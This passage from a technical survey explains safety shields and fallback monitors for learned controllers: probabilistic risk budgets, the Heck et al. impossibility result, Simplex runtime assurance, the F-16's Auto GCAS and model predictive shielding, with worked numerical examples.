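where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. At least one action always remains. In Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, policies with this shield needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

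If the safest action carries no risk, this rule makes the shield block every action that carries any. For every δ above 0, it therefore forbids flying east from 2A, just as the absolute shield does. An additive version of the rule avoids this by allowing any action whose risk exceeds the lowest by no more than a fixed amount.

Neither version limits the total risk of a flight. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) gives a small abstract example that can be pictured as a flight in three legs. On each of the first two legs, the drone can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 10% risk of a crash. The last leg has an unavoidable 10% risk. The operator accepts a total risk of 20%.

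The total crash risk is 10% with no shortcuts, 1 − 0.9² = 19% with one, and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% with two. So the drone may take one shortcut but not both. Under the rule with δ = 0.5, the shield allows the shortcut on the first leg because taking it and then flying safely has a risk of 19%, less than twice the safest option's 10%. On the second leg, the comparison is again between 19% and 10%, so the shield allows that shortcut too. A policy that takes both crashes in 27.1% of flights. A shield with a fixed threshold of 20% also wrongly allows both shortcuts.

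Koenighofer and colleagues knew of this weakness and accepted it. A shield that counts past risks would block an action because of a danger the drone has already survived, and they regard such shields as conservative and hard to compute. They have a point, because once the drone has completed the first leg, the chance of crashing on it no longer affects that drone. But an operator who sends out 1,000 drones under this shield could lose about 271 of them after agreeing to lose 200. If the limit applies to whole missions, the shield has to take earlier risks into account. The 3% and 5% thresholds in the wind experiment limit only the risk of single decisions.

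One remedy, used in *RECREG* (2026), is to give each step its own risk allowance in advance. The paper proves that the total risk stays within the limit if the allowances add up to no more than the limit and a backup policy meets the limit from the start. The allowances are hard to choose. Suppose a drone has four chances to take a shortcut with a 10% risk, and the limit is 10%. Equal allowances of 2.5% rule out the shortcut every time, although taking it once would stay within the limit. Giving the first step the whole 10% permits the shortcut only at that step.

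### Why no shield can offer both guarantees

Absolute shields prevent every violation and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that shields that allow some risk cannot always match this. For any limit on total risk strictly between 0 and 100%, there is an environment in which every shield either lets the risk exceed the limit or interferes with a policy that respects it.

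The proof uses only five states: a start, a left branch, a right branch, a violation and a safe end. From the start state, the system moves left or right with equal probability. In each branch the policy picks a safe action or a risky one, and the risky one always leads to the violation. The total risk may not exceed 50%.

| Risky action taken in | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither branch | 0% | Yes |
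| Left only | 50% | Yes |
| Right only | 50% | Yes |
| Both | 100% | No |

Suppose the system has gone left and the policy picks the risky action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with a policy that takes the risk only on the left, which is within the limit. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the risky action on the right, because otherwise a policy could take both risks and exceed the limit. The shield then interferes with a policy that takes the risk only on the right, which is also within the limit.

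The correct decision in the left branch depends on what the policy would have done in the right branch, and a shield has no information about that because the drone never went there. The same conflict arises with more realistic numbers. If each branch offers a shortcut with a 10% risk and the limit is 5%, the drone can take the shortcut in one branch without exceeding the limit, but not in both.

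The theorem covers shields that receive only the choices made along the current run. A program that could inspect the entire policy could calculate the policy's total risk directly. That is hard with a large neural network, and the policy keeps changing during training.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield cannot have both properties, Heck and colleagues design shields that keep one property and weaken the other. The *optimistic* shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in every branch the system did not enter. It never interferes with a policy that respects the limit, but it may let the total risk exceed the limit. In the five-state example, it allows the risky action on both sides. The *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in the branches not entered. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but in the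 example it blocks the risky action on both sides.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of "incurred risk". At each decision, it subtracts the lowest possible risk from the risk of the policy's choice, multiplies the difference by the probability of having reached that point, and adds the result to the total.

In the three-leg flight, the lowest possible risk is 0.10 and the limit is 0.20, which leaves a margin of 0.10. Suppose the policy takes the first shortcut half the time. That choice has a risk of 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.10 = 0.045. This is within the margin, so the optimistic shield allows the choice.

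The pessimistic shield measures how much safer the choice is than the worst possible behaviour. The worst behaviour has a 27.1% risk, so the policy has to be at least 7.1 percentage points safer. Taking the shortcut half the time is only 4.05 points safer, so the shield sends the drone along the safe route. That route is 8.1 points safer, so the shield then allows the shortcut on the second leg.

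The optimistic shield can fail as the flight continues. Suppose the policy always takes the second shortcut. If the drone flew the safe route first, which happens half the time, the second shortcut adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 and brings the incurred risk to 0.09. If it took the first shortcut and survived, which happens 45% of the time, the second adds 0.0405 and brings the incurred risk to 0.0855. Each figure leaves out the risk taken in the other case, so both stay within the margin of 0.1 and the shield never intervenes, even though the policy's total risk is 23%.

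A *saturated* shield stays within the limit but would break it if it left any additional policy unchanged. In the five-state example, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on the left and another only on the right. Others split the allowance, for instance by allowing the action up to half the time on each side. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one.

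The program instead builds the shield step by step. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of the policy's past decisions. It adds each decision to the allowed set if the worst policy that the enlarged set permits would still stay within the limit. The resulting shield depends on the order of the log. If the log begins with the risky action on the left, the program accepts it and later rejects the one on the right. If many unimportant risks come first, they can use up the allowance before the useful ones appear.

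This *offline* shield requires a log collected in advance. An *online* shield starts without one and extends itself between runs, but it must not do so during a run. If it could approve the risky action on either side as soon as the system went that way, the policy could take the risky action in both cases.

### Did the shields respect the limit?

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on two drone-delivery grids, a slippery corridor with a pit, and a power-management problem. The table shows the drone-grid results for a policy that ignores safety, with a limit of 20%. The intervention rate is the share of decisions in which the shield replaces the policy's choice.

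| Shield | Smaller grid: risk | Smaller grid: intervention rate | Larger grid: risk | Larger grid: intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | – | 91% | – |
| Absolute | 0% | 79% | 0% | 84% |
| Additive rule | 24% | 0% | 14% | 9% |
| Optimistic | 24% | 0% | 59% | 3% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 79% | 0% | 84% |
| Offline | 20% | 34% | 20% | 26% |
| Online | 16% | 46% | 20% | 27% |

The offline and online shields used most or all of the permitted risk and intervened far less often than the absolute shield. The pessimistic shield was safe but was no improvement on the absolute one. The optimistic shield's guarantee was weak in practice, and on the larger grid it let the risk reach almost three times the limit.

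The additive rule kept the risk within the limit on the larger grid with few interventions, but nothing guaranteed that result. In the power-management problem, it let a similar policy run unchanged at a risk of 48%, even when the limit was 1%.

The results also illustrate the impossibility theorem. On the smaller drone grid, a cautious policy had a risk of only 1.4% without any shield. This was already below the 5% limit, but the offline shield set to that limit still changed 14% of the policy's decisions.

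Heck and colleagues also built offline shields without memory, which use only the current state. These worked well for power management, but on the larger drone grid they blocked as much as the absolute shield. Whether a risk is acceptable often depends on what the drone has already done.

The extra computation was modest. The online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second, including simulation time, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the absolute shield. It slowed to about 300 on the smaller drone grid when runs lasted 200 steps instead of 50. Most offline shields neared their final intervention rate after 40,000 logged steps. All of these shields require an exact model, and the largest model tested had only 87,000 states.

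### Letting the policy divide the risk

The impossibility proof relies on the shield having no information about the other branch. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by having the policy supply it. Along with each action, the policy outputs a risk budget for every state that could come next. The shield accepts the output under two conditions:

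- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, is no higher than the current budget.
- No new budget is lower than the lowest possible risk from that state.

In the five-state example, the policy starts with a budget of 50%. It can assign 100% to the left branch and 0% to the right, or the reverse, or 50% to each. The average is 50% in every case, and each branch's budget determines what the shield allows there. Every policy that respects the limit matches some division of this kind, so the shield need not exclude any of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because their shields receive no budgets.

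The budget also provides the memory that the three-leg flight requires. It starts at 20%, and the first shortcut's 10% crash risk uses 10 of those 20 points. Dividing the remaining 10 points by the 90% of flights that survive gives a budget of 11.1%. The second shortcut has a risk of 19%, so the drone can then take it at most about one time in eight. If the drone flies the safe route first, the budget is still 20%, which is enough for the second shortcut.

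A drawback of this approach is that the policy has to learn how to divide the budget as well as how to fly. An existing policy that outputs no budgets needs retraining or an added component. The program also has to avoid underestimating the lowest possible risk. Without a time limit, repeating the recursive equation from zero approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a number that is too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use algorithms that provide an upper bound.

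### When the strength of the wind is uncertain

So far, the shield has used the true probability of wind, 5%. In practice, someone has to estimate that probability. If the wind displaced the drone in 5 of 100 trials, the best estimate is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. With 500 displacements in 10,000 trials, the interval is 4.6% to 5.4%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield from such intervals. Their version of the recursive equation assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow:

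x(s) = min over a of [ max over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′) ].

In cell 4B, where the drone crashes if the wind blows, the shield has to treat the risk as 11.3% after 100 trials and 5.4% after 10,000. A real shield needs somewhat wider intervals, because they must all be correct at once. The policy then divides a risk budget as before, with the average calculated for the worst case.

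The researchers compared this robust shield with one that treats the best estimates as exact. They tested both on two versions each of Pac-Man, a media-streaming task and a grid with bombs, using 10 to 20,000 samples for every action in every state.

| Samples | Shield built on best estimates | Robust shield |
|---|---|---|
| Few | High reward, but often exceeded the risk limit | Respected the limit, with low reward, or could not be built |
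| Many | Close to a shield with the exact model | Respected the limit, with reward close to that of the exact model |

Each evaluation covered only 15 runs, so the measurements alone are weak evidence of safety. The main evidence for the robust shield is the proof, which holds with 95% confidence. In the other 5% of cases, some interval does not contain the true probability and the guarantee does not apply.

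Collecting the samples could be the harder problem. The method needs trials of every action in every state, including flying east beside a wall, so the researchers drew them from a simulator. Even 10,000 trials without a southward wind cannot show that the wind never blows south, so the shield also needs as input either the set of possible displacements or the smallest probability that a possible displacement can have.

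Risks can still add up when a shield uses learned intervals. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds shields from such intervals, but it applies a threshold to each decision and ignores risk already taken, to keep the computation manageable. Its shields could therefore allow both shortcuts in the three-leg flight, even with perfect intervals.

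### A risk budget without a model

PROSH, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues developed in 2025, needs no environment model. It replaces the calculated risk with an estimate from a "cost critic", a neural network that learns to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action. Its constraint limits the expected cost.

The policy proposes probabilities for its actions and a budget for each one. If a proposed budget is lower than the critic's estimate for that action, PROSH raises it to the estimate. It then compares the average with the current budget. If the average is too high, PROSH mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, just often enough to bring the average down. Ignoring discounting, the share of that action is

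λ = (t − x) / (t − q),

where t is the average of the proposed budgets, x the current budget and q the estimated cost of the safest action. Suppose the budget is 0.5, the policy wants an action that costs 1, and a free alternative exists. Then λ = 0.5, and the system takes each action half the time. An absolute shield would always block the costly action and give up its reward.

The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's largest error is Δ, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, that is 200 times the error, so an error of 0.05 could put the expected cost 10 over budget. Nobody can measure Δ directly without knowing the true costs, and it is likely to be largest early in training. The proof that PROSH can find the best policy within the limit covers only environments without randomness.

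PROSH did better in tests than this loose bound might suggest. The tests covered six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each, and compared PROSH with five other algorithms, including CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute, a version of PPO that tracks the remaining safety budget.

| Task | Cost limit | Average cost with PROSH | Reward with PROSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 10 | Within the limit throughout | Equal to or above all the others |
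| Hopper, speed limit | 10 | Within the limit throughout | Below PPO-Saute, which was also safe |
| Point robot, circling | 10 | Within the limit after a few early steps | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, which exceeded the limit |
| Car robot, circling | 10 | Within the limit after a few early steps | Slightly below CPO and FOCOPS, which exceeded the limit |
| Point robot, reaching a goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, but not reliably | Below CPO and FOCOPS, which exceeded the limit |
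| Car robot, reaching a goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, above it in the upper part of the spread | Slightly below CPO and FOCOPS, which exceeded the limit |

On the two goal tasks, where the robot has to steer around hazards, only PPO-Saute stayed reliably within the limit, and it earned almost no reward. PROSH earned more by operating at an average cost close to 5 per run.

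## Aircraft and cars with a trusted backup controller

A shield needs a model detailed enough to judge every action, and engineers rarely have one for a whole aircraft or car. They often do have an older or simpler controller that they already trust. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses such a controller as a backup. It has three parts:

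- a high-performance controller that is too complex for anyone to certify
- a simple backup controller that engineers can certify
- a monitor that switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe

A learned policy can serve as the high-performance controller. Crenshaw (2008) describes the idea as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

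### Using code that nobody can verify

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, always sorts correctly, but they cannot prove this for a faster and more complex program. They can still use the fast program if a small verified component supervises it. This component lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, change or delete any, checks the result in one pass, and sets a timer. If the fast program returns a wrong answer or runs out of time, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

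Flight commands are harder to check because a monitor often cannot determine whether a single command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. If the backup controller could still stabilise the aircraft from that state, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two controllers, neither of them learned. The normal controller is complex software written for the 777. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

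Simplex was originally meant to make software upgrades safe. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe factories that kept outdated software because a faulty update could halt production. Running copies of one program on several computers and following the majority does not protect against software errors, since every copy contains the same ones. It also makes upgrades awkward, because a new version has no effect until the majority of the computers run it, and then any new bug takes effect too.

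In a demonstration of Simplex, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and inserted bugs. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

This tolerance works only if the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the backup and the monitor. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, achieve this for neural networks by dividing one chip into two isolated domains. The network runs in one domain under an ordinary operating system such as Linux. The sensors, monitor and backup run in the other, typically under an operating system with predictable timing. The monitor switches to the backup when the network's output is dangerous, and can also do so when the output arrives late.

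The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

### When to hand over

The switching rule uses a set of states R. No state in R violates a constraint, and if the backup takes control in R, the system stays in R. The monitor lets the learned policy act only if its action leads to a state in R, and otherwise uses the backup. By the same argument as for recoverable states, a system that starts in R never leaves it.

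R is usually smaller than the set of all recoverable states. Swerving might save a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop, but if the backup can only brake, the car's state is outside R.

The rule also has to allow for delay, because the backup does not take effect at once. Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup brakes with deceleration b. A time τ passes between the monitor's last successful check and the moment the brakes act. In the worst case, the learned policy accelerates at rate a during all of that time. The car then needs a distance of

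D = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / (2b).

The first two terms give the distance covered during the delay, and the last gives the braking distance from the higher speed. The monitor has to switch before the distance to the obstacle falls below D. With b = 5 m/s², τ = 0.5 s and a = 3 m/s², the distances are:

| Speed | Braking only | With the delay, at constant speed | With the delay, while accelerating |
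|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 10 m | 15 m | 18.6 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 40 m | 50 m | 56.6 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 90 m | 105 m | 114.6 m |

At 20 m/s, a monitor that ignored the delay would switch 16.6 metres too late.

Engineers need an upper limit for τ, because some handovers would come too late if they planned for the average delay. Sha and colleagues prove such a limit for a version of Simplex with three computers, in which two can vote to remove the one in control. Once its error becomes detectable, the computer in control is removed within two of the slowest computer's sampling periods. If the slowest computer takes four readings per second, the limit is half a second.

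### Monitors that switch too late or too early

Many monitors use a different rule. They predict what the high-performance controller will do over a fixed time and switch only if the prediction includes a violation. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can be unsafe, for the same reason as the next-state check on the cliff road. ("Runtime assurance" is the usual name in aerospace for monitoring with a fallback.)

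In the braking example, a car that accelerates from 20 m/s covers 21.5 metres in one second. A monitor that checks only the next second would leave the policy in control until the obstacle was 21.5 metres away, but the car needs at least 40 metres to stop. Checking further ahead would solve the problem for this car, but another system might take longer to fail than the period the monitor checks.

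Monitors can also switch to the backup controller too early. Reachability analysis calculates a set of states guaranteed to include every state the system could reach, given uncertain measurements. To guarantee this, the calculation usually includes some states the system could never reach, so the monitor may switch because of a collision that could not happen.

The rule based on R can also be too cautious. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the learned policy is about to steer around it. The monitor hands control to the backup anyway, because the backup can only brake. Miller and colleagues give an extreme example in which the experimental controller would move safely between a start state and a second state forever. The backup would cause a violation from the second state, so the rule never lets the experimental controller act.

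### Learning when to switch

Miller and colleagues treat switching itself as a reinforcement learning problem. At each step, the switching policy has two possible actions: use the experimental controller or use the backup. It earns a reward of 1 for each step with the experimental controller and receives a penalty for a violation. Like Thomas and colleagues, they derive a penalty large enough to make the best policy safe, provided a safe one exists. The reward in a violating state is

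p = −r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where r_max is the largest reward for one step, γ the discount factor and n the number of states. The rewards of an entire run can never add up to more than r_max / (1 − γ). In a system without randomness, a switching policy that depends only on the current state either reaches a violation within n steps or never does. Even after discounting, the penalty then outweighs everything the run could earn.

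The formula is impractical for large systems. With γ = 0.995 and a million states, the penalty would have about 2,180 digits. The researchers therefore replaced n with the maximum length of a run. For the aircraft this was 400 steps, which gives a penalty of about 1,485. With this change, the argument covers only violations within 400 steps.

In the aircraft scenario, a simulated wingman follows a leader through airspace with hills and buildings. The experimental and backup controllers are both hand-written, and only the switch between them is learned. The main differences are that the backup follows a different point behind the leader and does not accelerate to catch up. The table shows the share of time each monitor left the experimental controller in charge. Figures for the fixed set-ups are averages over three starting positions, except for the fleet, which had one.

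| Scenario | Simulation, fixed set-ups | Reachability, fixed set-ups | Learned switch, fixed set-ups | Reachability, 100 random runs | Learned switch, 100 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with adaptive cruise control | 68% | 15% | 64% | 20% | 65% |
| Vehicle following a leader | 67% | 26% | 50% | 7% | 57% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52% | 77% | 52% | 78% | 53% |
| Aircraft | 66% | 65% | 88% | 48% | 89% |
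| Fleet of four followers | – | 54% | 47% | 54% | 47% |

The learned switch did best with the aircraft, where it needed less than 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 185 for the reachability monitor and about 366 for the simulation monitor. But the reachability monitor left the experimental controller in charge for longer than the learned switch did in two scenarios, and the simulation monitor did so with the single vehicle.

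Neither the learned switch nor the reachability monitor allowed a violation in the random runs. In the fixed cruise-control set-ups, the simulation monitor allowed a violation in two of the three and the reachability monitor in one. The reachability monitor's violation is odd because in this scenario the monitor used a set of recoverable states, which should prevent violations if the car starts inside that set.

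A learned switch loses some of Simplex's appeal because the monitor, one of the parts engineers most need to trust, is now a neural network. The proof applies to the best switching policy. Training did not find that policy in the two scenarios where reachability did better, and 100 clean test runs cannot replace a proof.

The proof also assumes that the experimental controller's behaviour is fixed, so the switch might need retraining after an update to that controller. In Sha's version, by contrast, the audience could insert any bug.

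### Learned controllers in flight

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of a learned policy on a small satellite in orbit. The policy had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun moved towards the target, the policy turned the sensor away. It kept to the Sun limit but stopped meeting the target requirement after about 1,250 seconds.

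The researchers also tried a "watchdog", a statistical model that predicts from the network's internal activations how well the network will perform. On the flight data, the watchdog's prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the policy missed its target. That would leave plenty of time for a handover, although one flight is little evidence of how often such a watchdog raises false alarms or misses a problem.

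Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with further satellite hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in the calculation of the policy's commands and showed that commands came too quickly for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. A backup would face the same problem if its model ignored this settling time.

The design includes two kinds of guardrail. A switching guardrail hands control to a backup, such as one that turns the solar panels towards the Sun and contacts the ground. A filtering guardrail uses projection, as some shields do, to keep the command close to the policy's. Hobbs and colleagues leave evaluating the guardrails' performance to future work, so the published results are evidence for the policy and the watchdog but not for the fallback.

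*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, a review by Lu et al. (2026), reports trials of a learned controller on OPS-SAT, a European Space Agency satellite. The learned controller met an accuracy criterion of 1 degree per axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's own controller met it in three of seven. If both were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Lu et al. treat the satellite's own controller as context for the result, so the trials do not establish which is better. They also ask researchers to state how much authority a learned controller had and whether a person or safety system could intervene, because a successful flight is weaker evidence for the controller if something else corrected its mistakes.

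In a fighter aircraft, the backup can be a person. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that in July 2026 the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA flew a modified F-16 that an AI agent can control. A pilot on board can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The pilot must notice a problem and react in time, so human reaction time becomes part of τ. At 200 m/s, the aircraft travels 200 metres during each second the pilot hesitates.

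### The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16 also has a fallback that guards a human pilot rather than a learned policy. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the pilot is about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the system together.

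Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that combines the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether a collision is imminent. If so, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It runs without any action by the pilot, who can override it.

A simplified calculation shows how late the system can act. Suppose an F-16 is descending at 30 degrees and 200 m/s over flat ground. If levelling the wings takes one second, the aircraft loses 100 metres during that second. About 4 g of the 5 g pull then bends its path upwards, since the rest balances gravity. The path follows a circle with a radius of about 1,020 metres, so the aircraft loses another 137 metres before it flies level. The system therefore has to act at least 237 metres above the ground. As in the braking example, this is the distance lost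 during the delay plus the distance the backup manoeuvre needs.

A safety buffer makes early activation more likely. With a 100-metre buffer, the system would act at 337 metres, even if the pilot meant to pull up safely at 300. Engineers call this unnecessary intervention a nuisance activation.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had six earlier systems that only warned the pilot, often too early, so some pilots ignored them or switched them off. A warning was also useless to an unconscious pilot. The accident rate per flight hour had not changed, so the developers concluded that a successful system had to be "nuisance free" and able to take control.

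A backup controller avoids nuisance activations mainly by acting at the last moment, which leaves little room for error in its predictions. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* says that after 2010, engineers adjusted the trajectory predictions, automatic recoveries, altitude buffers and pilot interface to protect pilots in more situations while reducing the potential for nuisance activations.

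Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, probably because the two counts date from different times. The laboratory states that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from F-16s flying into terrain.

The saves are strong evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies. One rescued pilot was a trainee who had lost consciousness during a high-g manoeuvre (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). But a count of saves does not include the crashes the system failed to prevent or the times it activated unnecessarily, so it cannot confirm the 98% figure.

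The US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler aircraft, according to Aviation Week. In December 2026, Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Lockheed Martin would supply it for Israeli F-16s in a deal worth tens of millions of dollars.

### What can go wrong at the switch

Control can switch rapidly between the learned policy and the backup if the monitor returns control as soon as the distance rule allows. In the braking example, suppose the learned policy holds its speed whenever it is in charge. The backup brakes the car from 20 m/s to 7.5 m/s and hands back control. Half a second later, it has to brake again, to 2.8 m/s, and then to 1.1 m/s. The car never hits the obstacle, but the controllers alternate faster and faster as it moves closer.

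Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make some systems unstable, a more serious problem than discomfort. One remedy they mention is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. If the policy could resume only when the car had an extra 20 metres, the car would stop once and wait for the obstacle to move.

Safety filters are not necessarily smoother than Simplex. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among their drawbacks and favours Simplex for systems with limited computing power.

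**A backup that is unsafe in the present state.** On a wet road, the car's braking might drop from 5 to 2.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the monitor would then have to switch to the backup 102.8 metres from the obstacle. If R still wrongly assumes a dry road, the monitor may wait until 56.6 metres, and in the worst case the car hits the obstacle at 15.2 m/s (55 km/h) even though the handover works as designed.

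How well engineers can calculate R depends on the system. For their pendulum, Nesti and colleagues used a mathematical method that finds only states from which the backup will recover, though it may miss some. Their rover was too complex for this method, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles.

R also has to include every constraint that matters. For example, a car that brakes to avoid a collision could stop on a level crossing and be hit by a train. Some systems therefore simulate the backup controller before each action or use a planner as the backup.

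A backup controller can prevent every collision and still leave the car unable to complete its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most safety checks for automated driving cover collisions, road boundaries and single manoeuvres. The framework also checks whether the car could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget after following a command.

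The monitor and the backup may rely on the same measurements as the learned policy. If a distance sensor reads 10 metres too far, the monitor switches when the obstacle is actually 46.6 metres away instead of 56.6. In the worst case, the car is still moving at 10 m/s when it hits the obstacle. An extra margin would cover this error, as with the water tank's gauge, but it wouldn't help if the sensor missed the obstacle entirely.

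A second copy of the same sensor or program may fail in the same way. *GURU* (2026) describes a similar problem in nuclear plants, where a software fault can affect every identical copy at once, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or types of sensor to reduce shared failures. A radar that works independently of the policy's camera could trigger the brakes for an obstacle that the camera missed. If the car's monitor uses only the camera's list of objects, a certified backup adds no protection against that obstacle.

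A backup controller can return control to the learned policy too early. Hobbs and colleagues note that a trained network is typically deterministic, so it gives the same output for the same observation. If a strange object made the policy accelerate, the policy will probably accelerate again if it regains control in front of the same object. This can happen even if the distance to the object is safe by then, because the object that caused the error is still there.

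A system could return control to a learned policy more carefully by adapting the procedure that Sha and colleagues designed for software upgrades. In that procedure, the new program receives live data and calculates commands, but the system does not use them. The new program takes control only after its commands have settled, and the system can switch back if the change fails. A monitor could test a learned policy in the same way, although good commands during the test would not prove that the policy can handle the situation that caused the handover.

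The trainee regained consciousness during the automatic recovery and pulled up harder. If he had still been unconscious when the manoeuvre ended, the aircraft could have begun another descent. Auto GCAS keeps running after it returns control, so it could have acted again if the first recovery had left enough height.

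## Robots that plan around an obstacle instead of stopping

In the Simplex architecture, engineers work out in advance the states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe. This is often impossible for a robot among obstacles, because those states depend on where every obstacle is, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) proposed checking at runtime only the state the robot is about to enter.

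### Simulating the backup before every action

Model predictive shielding (MPS) repeats three steps:

1. The learned policy proposes an action, and a simulator calculates the next state.
2. From that state, the simulator runs the backup controller for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches a safe resting state without breaking a constraint on the way, the real robot takes the policy's action. Otherwise it takes the backup's action.

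A robot can stay safe indefinitely in a safe resting state, such as a car standing still, a quadcopter hovering or a walking robot standing upright.

Suppose the ten-cell cliff road has an obstacle in cell 10 instead of a drop, and the backup controller brakes. In cell 3 at speed 4, the policy proposes holding its speed, which leads to cell 7. In simulation, the backup then slows the robot to speed 3, and it hits the obstacle in cell 10, so the real robot brakes in cell 3.

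The safety proof uses the same inductive argument as Simplex. If the robot starts in a state from which the backup can safely stop it, every action that passes the check leads to another such state, and so does every step the backup takes.

The proof assumes that the simulator predicts every movement exactly, with no randomness, and that the sensors locate the obstacles correctly. The robot's resting states also have to stay safe, so it can't stop in the path of a swinging door.

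Each check takes time proportional to N. If N is too small, the shield rejects some safe actions but doesn't accept unsafe ones. Counting a check that runs out of time as failed also doesn't let unsafe actions through, whereas SOFAI accepts the fast solver's move when time is short.

Bastani builds the backup from a recovery policy, which brings the robot near a resting state, and a simple feedback controller, which keeps it there. Only the controller needs a proof. The recovery policy can be a neural network, because the simulator checks each recovery before the robot has to rely on it.

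Bastani tested this on a cart that had to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the unshielded learned policy stayed within the limit and travelled further than the shielded version. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy was outside the limit almost all the time, while the shielded version never exceeded it. A third version, with a shield but no recovery policy, was also safe but hardly moved because it could not leave the area around its resting states.

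The simulator in this test matched the system being controlled, so the result doesn't show how MPS performs with an inaccurate model. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances. According to Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, that extension relies on heuristics that break the guarantee. Goodall instead learns the model from data and proves a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that these shields also require someone to describe the safe states in advance.

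### What stopping costs

On the road with the obstacle, the backup starts braking in cell 3 and stops the robot in cell 9. If the policy keeps proposing to drive straight on, the shield keeps rejecting this, and the robot stays there. This is safe, but a poor result if there is a free lane beside the obstacle.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this loss *recovery regret*. It is the reward lost by following the backup instead of the best behaviour, averaged over the states the robot visits:

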